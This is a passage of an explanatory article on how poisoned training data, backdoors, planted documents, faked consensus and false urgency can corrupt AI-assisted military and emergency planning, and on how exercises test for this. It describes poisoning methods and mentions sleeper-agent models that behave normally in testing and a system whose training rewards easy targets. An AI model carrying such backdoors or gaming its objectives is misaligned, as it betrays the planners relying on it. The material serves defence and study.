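# Poisoned data, false consensus and false urgency in AI-assisted planning, and how exercises test for them

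## AI decision support in planning and the kinds of attack on it

An AI decision-support system summarises information, forecasts events or recommends actions for people making a decision. Defence staffs, emergency managers and hospitals use these systems when they receive more reports, images and readings than their people can work through. The system's advice depends on this material, so an adversary can try to cause a bad decision by corrupting the material instead of targeting the decision-makers directly. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data an AI system learns from or looks up in order to change its output. An adversary can also make one source look like many that agree, or make a decision seem more urgent than it is.

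*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of decision support software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees that programmers wrote by hand. The paper describes the software's role using the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of command from the American colonel John Boyd. In the observe and orient phases, the software sorts raw reports into a coherent picture, and for the decide phase it generates and ranks courses of action. Developers now build such software with machine learning, in which it learns patterns from large amounts of data. Many also add a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and this forms the core of most recent planning assistants. The use of machine learning matters for security because whoever supplies the training data has some influence over the patterns the software learns.

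### Systems in use in 2026

The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to label drone imagery. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cited a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 users in September 2026. In the same month, Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quoted the department's AI chief as saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. This consolidation presumably saves money and training, but it also leaves fewer separate tools for an analyst who doubts a result to check it against.

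Maven takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which draws here on Palantir's public demonstrations. Image-recognition software puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. The director of the US geospatial intelligence agency said the system can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, but that figure doesn't measure how fast staff review them. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. Maven also uses Anthropic's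 language model Claude, according to the same report.

A second Palantir product, MetaConstellation, combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with ship-identification signals and social media posts. Wood and colleagues describe it largely from the company's own claims. Users can question it in plain language and write rules that trigger automatic notifications. Outsiders could exploit both the posts and the rules, because anyone can post, and a person who can push a reading past a rule's threshold can set off an alert.

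Wood and colleagues name medicine as the most notable field for decision support outside defence. A familiar kind of hospital software checks a new prescription against the patient's record and warns the doctor of a dangerous combination, but the doctor may override the warning. The stakes and data differ from Maven's, but in both cases the software uses records to produce a recommendation, and a person is responsible for the result.

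Such systems also change what a planning staff does. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College Press, argues that AI redistributes mental work across people and machines rather than just speeding up staff work. Staff officers used to collect, correlate and interpret reports by hand. Now software sorts the data, detects anomalies and generates candidate explanations, while people judge what the results mean and how much risk to accept. Pfaff's example is the section that plans fire support for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using AI did work that had taken far more people during the Iraq War. Tom's Hardware gives a reported figure of 2,000 for the earlier section. The change probably also makes staff less likely to notice some odd patterns in the reports. A clerk who reads every incoming report may notice that twelve of them share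 a spelling mistake, but software now does much of that reading.

### A flood-evacuation cell

A small invented case shows the same arrangement in a civilian setting. A river county's flood-evacuation cell has five members: a duty officer, who makes the decisions, and specialists in water levels, roads, shelters and public information. Their AI assistant ranks three evacuation routes and six shelters, and updates the rankings every ten minutes. It uses river gauges, road sensors, official reports from the police, the weather service and shelter managers, and public posts by residents. The valley road is the fastest route but the first to flood. The bridge road is slower, and the hill road stays dry but is too narrow for coaches. Among the shelters, the school is on high ground and the sports hall is on low ground near the river.

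One night the river rises, and water will reach the valley road in six hours. Moving everyone along the road takes three hours, so the duty officer can spend up to three hours on checks before ordering the evacuation. The sound plan is to send people along the valley road to the school.

The cell rehearses nights like this in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to an unfolding scenario. A control cell runs the exercise and introduces events, messages and data items, called injects, during play. Some injects may be false, and the control cell knows which. The exercise tests resilience, which is how well a team keeps making sound decisions, notices corruption and recovers when some of its inputs are false.

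### The path of information and where attacks enter it

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment. In training, a developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs fit. The county's supplier took a general language model and trained it further on records of past floods, with their gauge readings, road closures and shelter openings. Poisoned training data enter at this stage. If somebody alters the records so that the valley road appears to have flooded early every time, the assistant will tend to rank that road low on the night of a flood, even though every item in that night's feeds is true. During training, attackers can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen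 trigger is present.

The assistant's training ends long before the flood begins, so it also needs current facts. In retrieval, the system searches documents or databases and gives the model what it finds before the model answers. This adds text to the question without changing the model's internal numbers. The cell's library holds the county flood plan, bridge inspection reports, and notices from the road authority and local news sites. A planted document works only if it gets into that library, ranks high enough in the search to be retrieved, and outweighs the other results. A single forged inspection report about a cracked bridge pier might meet all three conditions. Coordinated narrative insertion makes success more likely by placing the same false story in many outlets or documents, so that people and AI systems encounter it repeatedly.

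Live feeds supply current information, such as gauge readings, police messages and residents' posts. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military risk by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists spoofed sensor data as a separate attack from poisoned training data. The feeds are also the natural entry point for a faked consensus signal. A consensus signal is anything read as a sign that many sources agree, such as matching reports, votes, ratings or several AI agents reaching one answer. Attackers usually fake one with Sybil sources, which appear to be many sources but are controlled by one actor. For example, forty posts about a closed bridge would be strong evidence if they came from forty residents who had seen the barrier, but they are worth about as much as one post if one person runs all forty accounts.

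The model then turns its inputs into a recommendation. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's use case, analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. The flood cell receives the same kind of list for roads and shelters. By this stage, a corrupted input is hard to recognize. The forty accounts appear only as a lower ranking for the bridge road, perhaps with a note that multiple residents report a closure.

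A person then reviews the system's output, and some kinds of output are easier to check than others. Pfaff points out that an operator can compare a system's identification of a tank with the sensor data, but cannot know in advance whether a recommended course of action will work. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

A false urgency cue is a message or data item that makes a decision seem to need an answer sooner than it does. It usually arrives before the review stage, through a feed or a message, but does its damage during review. In the memo's use case, new intelligence indicates that a target is about to move, the analyst asks for fresh options from assets already on station, and the revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. Rosen and Anderson-Samways treat the intelligence as true, but if an adversary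 had planted it, the staff would have weighed extra risk to civilians against a deadline that did not exist. In the flood cell, a forged warning that a levee will fail within forty minutes would take away the three hours available for checks.

After the decision, the assistant logs the inputs, the ranking, the duty officer's choice and the outcome. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that developers continuously or periodically retrain a model on such operational data, so false data that enters through a live feed can return as training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the standard taxonomy of attacks on AI by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an industrial case. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant because normal readings drift over time.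 An attacker can mimic the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack.

The safeguard here is provenance, the record of where information came from and what was done to it. If a bridge is falsely reported closed and the log records only "bridge closed", without the accounts that reported it, the false closure is passed to next year's model as fact.

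### Error, prompt injection and classic deception

An attack differs from ordinary error because someone chooses the mistake. A gauge clogged with debris gives wrong readings regardless of which road matters that night, whereas an attacker picks the road, the hour and the direction of the error. Vassilev and colleagues therefore exclude inaccuracy outside adversarial use from their taxonomy. In a single case, the two are harder to tell apart than this definition suggests. Pfaff observes that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. The outcome alone will seldom show whether somebody tampered with the inputs, so investigators also need to know the inputs' provenance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also distinguish misalignment, in which a model pursues objectives that diverge from its operators' intent without any adversary.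 Their example is a system that ranks easily confirmed targets above more valuable ones because its training happened to reward that.

Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the command in something the system will read, such as an instruction to put the sports hall first, written in white text on a white web page. The forged bridge report contains a false claim rather than a command, and the assistant goes wrong by processing it as it normally would.

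Usage of the term "data poisoning" differs. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for training data and classify the poisoning of a searchable knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, since both require control of a resource the system reads. Separating false claims from hidden commands is still useful in practice. One defence they list, filtering out instructions from third-party sources, might well catch the white text but would miss the forged report because it contains no instructions.

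Classic deception targets the human staff directly. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main landing would be near Calais. One agent, known as Garbo, reported on behalf of more than two dozen sub-agents he had invented, who were in effect Sybil sources.

With AI-assisted planning, a planted document can mislead planners even though a person may never open it. Garbo's reports had to convince an intelligence officer, whereas a planted document has to be retrieved by a search index and used by a model. A single success can also affect every office that uses the same system. The old methods still work, and an attacker could send a forged levee warning straight to the duty officer's phone, bypassing the AI.

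### What the attacker wants and what it takes

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in March 2025. Two of its broad categories, theft of information and misuse of AI systems, need not change the advice a planner receives. Attacks on availability and integrity matter more here. The first deny users timely and reliable service, and the second make the system produce output that suits the attacker. Among poisoning attacks, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish those that degrade the system generally, those that change its behaviour in targeted ways and those that insert backdoors.

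General degradation, or availability poisoning, lowers a model's overall accuracy until it is unusable. In an early demonstration, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on them began to flag legitimate messages as spam. The simplest technique is label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to training examples, such as "flooded" in place of "dry". The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but may have to mislabel a large share of the training data. Routine accuracy measurements usually reveal damage this broad.

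Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen cases without affecting the rest. One variant targets a whole subpopulation, which in the county's data might be every record of the valley road. The attacker needs minimal knowledge of the model, and the number of false records needed grows with the size of the subpopulation, so targeting a single road takes few of them. Average accuracy on the other roads and shelters could stay the same. Vassilev and colleagues consider targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and cite an impossibility result for the subpopulation variant.

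A backdoor stays dormant until a trigger appears in the model's input. In BadNets, the first published attack of this type, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. For a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. The attack requires a lot of access, because the attacker has to corrupt the training and later get the trigger into a live input. The trigger also has to be rare in normal use, or the backdoor will be discovered. An attacker who supplies the model can build in the backdoor without poisoning anyone else's training data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call the military version a sleeper agent, and imagine one that behaves normally in testing but targets allied forces once specific conditions arise.

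An attacker can gain access to training data without breaking into a system. Publishers of large training sets often provide a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings, black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box anywhere in between. White-box attacks serve mainly to test a system against the worst case, and black-box attacks are the most practical. An attacker with partial knowledge can design poisoned data against a substitute model and count on it to work against the real one.

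| Attack | Point of entry | Place in the NIST taxonomy | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training and retraining | Data poisoning, for general or targeted effect | Control of some training records |
| Backdoor | Training, then a live input | Backdoor poisoning | Control of training data or of the model, and a way to present the trigger |
| Planted documents | Retrieval | Indirect prompt injection | Control of a document or page the system searches |
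| Faked consensus signals | Live feeds and retrieval | No category of its own | Many accounts, sites or reports |
| False urgency cues | Live feeds and messages to staff | No category of its own | One believable channel, such as a sensor or an account |

Faked consensus and false urgency fit the taxonomy poorly because it sorts attacks largely by what the attacker controls: the training data, the model, the queries, or the resources the system reads. Those categories cover a single planted post or spoofed gauge. A faked consensus does harm through the apparent agreement between items, each of which may look unremarkable, and a false deadline does harm by leaving the reviewer less time. Neither attack requires any knowledge of the model. An attacker has to get into an archive or the supplier's systems to alter the county's flood records, but anyone who can open forty accounts can use them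 to post false reports that a bridge is closed.

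## Three views of how serious the threat is

Forty fake accounts cost very little, but they matter only if they change a decision, and analysts disagree about how often that happens. Some regard corrupted data as a strategic danger because it spreads through AI systems before any user sees it. Sceptics reply that deliberate attacks are harder to carry out than research papers suggest, and that ordinary errors do more harm. Others focus on the people who use the systems, and argue that poor checking turns wrong answers into wrong decisions. The disagreement matters because a defence ministry or a river county with a fixed budget has to choose between vetting its data, making its systems more reliable in general, and training its staff.

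### Corrupted data as a strategic danger

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, makes the strategic case at length. It defines data poisoning broadly, to include tampering with training data, ready-made models and the reference sources that AI systems search.

On this view, a poisoner needs neither the access to a protected system that hackers usually need nor the audience that propagandists need. The poisoner may only need to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it. Developers then bring it into the system through ordinary work, such as copying public data, downloading a shared model or connecting a search tool. A planner may encounter the effect much later, as a slightly wrong summary or ranking, without seeing the material that caused it. Teaching staff to recognise propaganda would therefore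 do little against this kind of attack.

Hershkovitz explains how corruption spreads by comparing an AI system to a three-storey building, with data on the ground floor, the algorithms that learn from them in the middle, and the applications people use at the top. Corrupted data can lead an application to produce a distorted assessment or recommendation, and its users can seldom see the data or algorithms beneath it.

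One corrupted resource can also reach many users. Defence and intelligence agencies often take a public model and fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data. An adversary who poisoned the public model could influence a classified system without breaching a classified network. Agencies that build on the same model would tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose three neighbouring counties bought flood assistants built on one poisoned model, and all three assistants rated low-lying shelters as safe. Their agreement would look reassuring even though it came from a single source.

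Analysts who might catch an AI assistant's mistake often rely on Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets, which developers also use to train models. If someone has altered the Wikipedia article on a dam, an analyst who doubts the assistant's account of it may check the article and find that the two agree.

Timing favours the attacker too. An adversary can plant a backdoor in peacetime and save it for a crisis, while defenders remain unsure whether their models are clean. Other corruption might never become obvious. If a poisoned forecasting model slightly underestimates how many spare parts one base needs, its operators may mistake the error for ordinary drift in accuracy. Analysts using satellite surveillance may have no one on the ground to check a classification, and Hershkovitz thinks an error there could last for months. Even the suspicion of poisoning does harm, because leaders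 who distrust their tools slow down, overrule the tools or stop using them.

Defending against poisoned data takes more resources than poisoning it. Poisoned records that look valid are hard for screening tools to detect, and audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions. Techniques for removing the influence of bad data from a trained model are often only partly effective, so the most reliable remedy is to retrain the model on verified data. Hershkovitz concludes that agencies should assume some poisoning will succeed, keep track of where their data came from, and rehearse decisions with AI output that is plausible but unreliable.

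The evidence in the primer is stronger on how poisoning works than on how much damage it has done. Hershkovitz relies on four cases:

- In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly got it to post abusive messages by feeding it abuse.
- In 2018, a study of data on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, showed that small changes to patient records could mislead a model that recommends doses.
- In 2023, researchers showed how an attacker could tamper with Wikipedia and with LAION, a large collection of web images and captions, before developers used them for training.
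- The Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation, places manipulated stories where AI systems may pick them up.

The warfarin and web-data cases were research demonstrations, and Tay's corruption was obvious within a day. None of the four cases involved a planning staff that acted on poisoned advice. Hershkovitz could reasonably reply that few cases would become known because successful poisoning is hard to detect, but the actual frequency would still be unknown.

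In one of the primer's physical examples, researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. The study Hershkovitz cites for this used models trained on clean data, so it shows that classifiers are fragile but is not evidence of poisoning.

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), produced by the research institute's European arm for the UK Foreign Office, looks beyond single decisions to relations between states. The researchers analysed five scenarios to explore how attacks on AI in military systems or critical infrastructure might affect strategic stability, roughly the condition in which rival powers see little reason to strike first. They concluded that such attacks may shift the balance from defence towards offence. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* offers a plausible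 reason. A cyberattack often takes less expertise and money than designing and training the system it targets, and making a system more resilient often reduces its performance.

Several of the other findings concern misjudgement between governments. AI models sometimes fail without any interference, so a government whose system malfunctions may not know whether an enemy caused the failure. Officials who blame a rival for an ordinary fault may retaliate against a state that did nothing, while dismissing an attack as a fault leaves the corrupted system in use. Non-state groups can now also obtain the means of attack, so there are more possible culprits. Conventional and nuclear forces share some command and communications systems, and an attack on the conventional side could accidentally reach nuclear systems. RAND adds that Britain's defence could lose credibility with allies and adversaries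 if they merely believe its AI is vulnerable.

Scenarios can trace how far the consequences of an attack might spread, but they can't show how often an attack would succeed. That uncertainty matters less for some of RAND's recommendations, such as fallback systems, reviews after serious incidents and communication channels with rivals, because they would also be useful after an ordinary malfunction.

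### Doubts about deliberate attacks

Sceptics can draw on an older report from the same institute, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In it, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues noted that researchers had published thousands of papers on fooling AI, and asked which of the attacks would work in a war. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US Department of Defense than the academic literature implied.

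Their test case sets a Blue side, the Pentagon, against a Red side that wants to hide one valuable asset. Blue searches with cameras, imaging radar and receivers that pick up radio signals. AI systems analyse each feed, another system combines the results, and people review only the positive detections. Red has to make the AI miss the asset, and if it succeeds, no reviewer will look for it.

The researchers found it easy to fool an AI in tests on a computer. They trained a small image classifier that labelled 73 percent of clean images correctly, then altered the images to mislead it. With complete knowledge of the classifier, they cut its accuracy to 8 percent, worse than random guessing among the ten categories. Keeping the model secret gave it little protection in this experiment. Without access to the classifier's design or training data, the researchers built a substitute, designed the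 attack against that, and cut accuracy to 18 percent. When they blurred the substitute's training images to imitate an enemy with different sensors, the attack still cut accuracy to 20 percent.

The attack was hard to deliver. The researchers could change any pixel, but Red would have to break into Blue's network to do that. Once inside, it could launch more destructive attacks. From outside, Red has to put stickers, paint or reflective material on the asset, or alter its radio signals. It also has to fool enough sensors that Blue misses the asset even after combining their results. Older ways of hiding an asset are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

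Zhang and colleagues also expected defenders to recover. They compared AI to radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's devices and the side that adapted faster gained the advantage. Once Blue detects an attack, its engineers can often easily update the model against that example. They need days or weeks to develop countermeasures, hours to distribute a software update and weeks to train staff. Detection is the uncertain step, and may depend on luck, the frequency of spot checks or statistical alerts.

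One result gives some support to the worry that defence takes a lot of resources. It concerns a defence that splits the training data into portions, trains a separate model on each, and switches models if an enemy steals the one in use. Unless Blue had unlimited data, this generally did more harm than good, because each model learned from less data and became easier to attack.

The report covers only part of the present problem. Red could also use deception, in which decoys produce false alarms until they overwhelm Blue's reviewers, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later work. Planted documents, faked consensus and false deadlines are closer to decoys than to camouflage, since the attacker adds something false. The report also concerned classifiers that sort images and signals, whereas many planning assistants now read text.

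That change matters for the argument about delivery. The report appeared on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2026 the Pentagon said more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. When a language model searches the web or an archive of open sources, an attacker can deliver a false claim by publishing it, without breaking into the network.

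Some of the sceptics' arguments still hold. Combining independent sensors makes an attack harder. For example, a forged report that the bridge is closed is less convincing if a road sensor shows cars crossing it. Deceiving the staff directly may also be simpler than corrupting the AI.

The 2022 report compared attacks on AI with other ways of hiding an object, not with accidents, so the claim that ordinary failures do more harm needs other evidence. Some comes from a deadly US strike on a school during the war with Iran. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, US officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and analysts either missed public information about a school inside the Revolutionary Guard compound or failed to add it to the targeting database. An enemy could have created the same gap by deleting a database entry,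 but in this account it came from human error. Semafor argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. More automation might therefore reduce some ordinary failures while giving attackers more systems to attack.

However, sceptics can't settle the matter by counting known incidents. Investigators can recognise an accident more easily than a well-hidden attack, so the public record probably understates attacks by an unknown amount.

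### People and procedures as the weakest point

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, rates people as more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, the three things an AI system depends on. Staff fall for phishing emails and other manipulation, they have cognitive biases, and they may lose skills as they hand more tasks to machines.

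According to the study, danger arises in two ways. First, AI shortens the time available for decisions and increases the volume of data, and both can work against the commander. Without checks on safety and data quality, large amounts of noisy data can leave a staff more confused than it was without the system. Second, small faults in a complicated system can combine into what specialists call a normal accident, a failure that nobody intended but that the system's design made likely sooner or later. Such accidents also make foreign interference hard to identify, which is the ambiguity that RAND's scenarios showed.

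Supporters of this view would look first at how the flood cell works. Forty fake posts about a closed bridge do little harm if someone is assigned to check who posted them and the cell can phone a police officer near the bridge. Without those checks, one honest but mistaken resident could cause the same wrong decision.

The Atlantic Council also found that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. An adversary can steal a model, poison its training data, spoof sensors, disable data links or damage hardware. Military organisations have long experience of espionage, spoofing and sabotage. The consequences differ, however, because once NATO depends on these systems, interference could affect its ability to see, decide and act under pressure.

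This finding is in tension with RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), which emphasises how attacks on AI differ from attacks on traditional software. A rule-based program gives predictable outputs, so an engineer can look for the faulty rule. A trained model may have no faulty line of code, because its behaviour comes from data and from internal representations that people can't easily read. Hershkovitz's primer takes a position somewhere between the two. It traces poisoning back to ideological editing of Wikipedia, manipulation of search rankings and coordinated forum posts that create an appearance of consensus, but argues that language models have greatly increased the risk.

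Much of this disagreement disappears if the attacks are considered separately from the precautions against them. Poisoning a training set is specific to machine learning, but many useful precautions are old ones, such as limiting who can change records, keeping a backup and confirming a surprising report through another channel. The disagreement remains where familiar precautions fail. For example, a conventional security audit could find that nobody had broken into the county's systems but miss that the county's supplier had downloaded a poisoned model.

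The study's scenarios are similarly restrained about AI. In "guarded opportunism", disciplined cybersecurity and a resilient power supply keep the problems manageable. In "minority report", leaders overestimate the short-term benefits of AI and race for advantages that don't exist. In "brave new world", which the researchers judge more dangerous but less likely, states come to treat nuclear weapons as a legitimate means of disabling an enemy's AI. The researchers' recommendations include continuous AI training for commanders, operators and policymakers, and secondary systems that staff have rehearsed using.

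The researchers reached these conclusions through horizon scanning, expert interviews, an off-the-record workshop in Washington and scenario exercises. These methods collect informed opinion but don't measure how often people miss corrupted advice, or whether better-trained people miss it less often. The ranking of people as the most vulnerable element is therefore a considered judgement that still needs testing.

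Reporting on the strikes against Iran shows why procedures still deserve attention. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes target vetting, an optional process that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Even if nobody skipped it, a check that staff can omit is a weak defence against error or attack, especially when they are in a hurry.

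Hershkovitz's argument includes a strong objection to relying on procedures. A poisoned model may produce advice that looks normal and agrees with the sources a careful reviewer would consult, leaving the reviewer nothing to notice. Better procedures would then have to start before review, with the choice of data and suppliers.

### The Chinese ship

A case reported in September 2026 bears on all three views. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described for CNN how a false intelligence report had set off a military operation that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many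 other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so their agreement adds no independent support.

The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

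Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had made a mistake. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage. CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. It is also unclear from the published accounts what prompted the late check. It may have been a routine safeguard that worked as intended, which would probably catch a similar error again, or it may have been luck.

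The retellings also disagree about who combined open sources with classified signals intelligence. Ynetnews reports that the chatbot did, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied the mixture. If the chatbot searched open sources by itself, a planted web page could have entered the analysis without anyone choosing to include it, whereas an analyst selecting the material would have had an opportunity to question it first.

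The known facts point to an error, and none of the accounts mentions an adversary, so the episode provides no direct evidence that a deliberate attack would have worked. It is still relevant to those who see corrupted data as a strategic danger, because commanders saw a finished report in a familiar format, with no obvious sign that its central claim came from a chatbot. Poisoned advice would reach its users in much the same way. The episode also shows how much a single wrong identification can set in motion, and an enemy who could cause one deliberately could choose the ship and the moment. If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing might well have doubted an explanation that blamed a chatbot, which is the kind of misjudgement between governments that concerns RAND.

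The main lesson for sceptics is that the near miss required no attacker. According to The Indian Express, one of CNN's sources said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. If such errors are common, requiring a second source for serious claims would be worthwhile even if no adversary ever interferes. But one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and it doesn't show how hard a deliberate attack would have been.

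The view that blames procedures gets the most direct support. The analyst passed on a false conclusion, and the report then moved through the military until a late check stopped it. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* recounts that officials told CNN there was no single standard for verifying information from AI tools. One source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials described pressure to produce intelligence faster.

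Even so, the episode doesn't establish that people are weaker than the software. The chatbot made the original error, and people eventually corrected it. A more accurate chatbot or an earlier check might have prevented the episode. Labeling the cargo identification in the report as AI-generated could also have helped, because it would have shown commanders which claim to verify. Such a label is a simple form of provenance and would be useful against both mistakes and attacks.

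### The questions on which the views part

Six factual questions divide these views, and the answers would change where a careful organisation spends its money.

1. Does corrupted training data reach planning systems? The strategic view gains support from an experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. Sceptics can ask whether such corruption survives the filtering, further training and testing that come between a public dataset and a working planning tool.

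2. Do planted documents and coordinated stories change the advice? The Pravda network publishes false stories on a large scale, but the number of planted pages is a poor measure of the danger, because a planning system may never retrieve most of them.

3. Do AI systems mistake repetition for independent agreement? If an assistant treats forty posts from one person as forty witnesses, a faked consensus is cheap, and adding more sources may give a false sense of safety. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to recommend combining sensors, but a camera and a radar observe the same object separately. Forty copied posts do not.

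4. Does false urgency defeat checking? The Atlantic Council study treats shortened decision times as a major danger. On the Chinese ship, officials found time for a check after aircraft had taken off, so time pressure doesn't always prevent one. In that case, though, nobody is known to have been pushing a false deadline in order to stop them.

5. Do people notice when the advice is corrupted? The answer largely decides between the strategic and procedural views. If trained reviewers catch most corrupted advice, training them is money well spent. If corrupted and sound advice look the same to them, protection has to come earlier, from control over data and models.

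6. Do exercise results predict performance in a real crisis? Hershkovitz wants agencies to run wargames with unreliable AI output, and the Atlantic Council wants NATO to rehearse its secondary systems. A staff that expects false injects, however, may check its information more carefully during an exercise than it would on an ordinary night.

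## Does corrupted training data reach planning systems?

The language model inside a planning assistant usually goes through several rounds of training, often at different companies. In pretraining, a developer trains it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using smaller, better-controlled sets of examples. A supplier such as the county's may then fine-tune it on the supplier's own records. Corrupted data can enter at any of these stages, but it matters to a planner only if it survives the later stages and changes the advice in a way that serves the attacker.

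### How poisoned examples change a model

Changing labels is the crudest way to poison training data. If a dry road is marked as flooded, anyone who rereads the county's archive has a fair chance of catching the error, because the label contradicts the gauge reading beside it.

Correctly labelled examples can also mislead. The attacker could add forty accurate records of the valley road, all from the worst storms of the century, and the archive would then make the road look far more dangerous than it is. With images, the attacker can leave the labels unchanged and alter the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. A backdoor also needs a trigger, so the attacker adds examples that always pair a chosen phrase with the unwanted behaviour.

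Researchers often describe the attacker's problem as an optimisation with two levels:

> maximise A(M(P)) over all P in S, where M(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ P)

C is the clean training data, P is the poison, and C ∪ P is the two combined. θ is the model's internal numbers. L is the loss, a score for how badly the model fits its training data, and training searches for the θ that makes this score as low as possible. M(P) is the model the developer gets after unknowingly training on the poison. S is the range of poison the attacker could realistically insert, for example "at most forty records, all with true labels". A measures how well the finished model does what the attacker wants, such as the share of flood nights on which the assistant ranks the valley road last. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would also subtract points from A for mistakes on ordinary nights.

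An exact solution would require retraining the model for every candidate set of poisoned documents P, which takes too much computation with a large language model. Attackers therefore use smaller substitute models or make informed guesses about which documents will work.

A few hundred poisoned documents among millions can influence a model because most of the other documents have no bearing on the behaviour the attacker wants. If a trigger phrase never occurs in the clean data, no clean example teaches the model a different response to it. Many people expected large models to be safe because the loss in the formula is normally an average over all the training data, which a few hundred documents barely affect.

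Fake ratings exploit the same weakness in a simpler kind of system. A conventional recommender system uses other people's ratings to predict what someone will want. The county might, for example, rank its shelters by their average rating from past evacuees. The sports hall has 20 ratings that average 3 stars, and the school averages 4. An attacker who adds 21 five-star ratings raises the sports hall's average to 4.02 and puts it first. Many recommenders give more weight to users with similar tastes, so a careful attacker makes each fake account resemble real users by rating popular items the way most people do, then adds one false rating for the target. Operators can search for accounts with nearly identical histories or give new accounts less weight, although the second measure also discounts honest newcomers.

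### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether clean data dilutes poison. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36 were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

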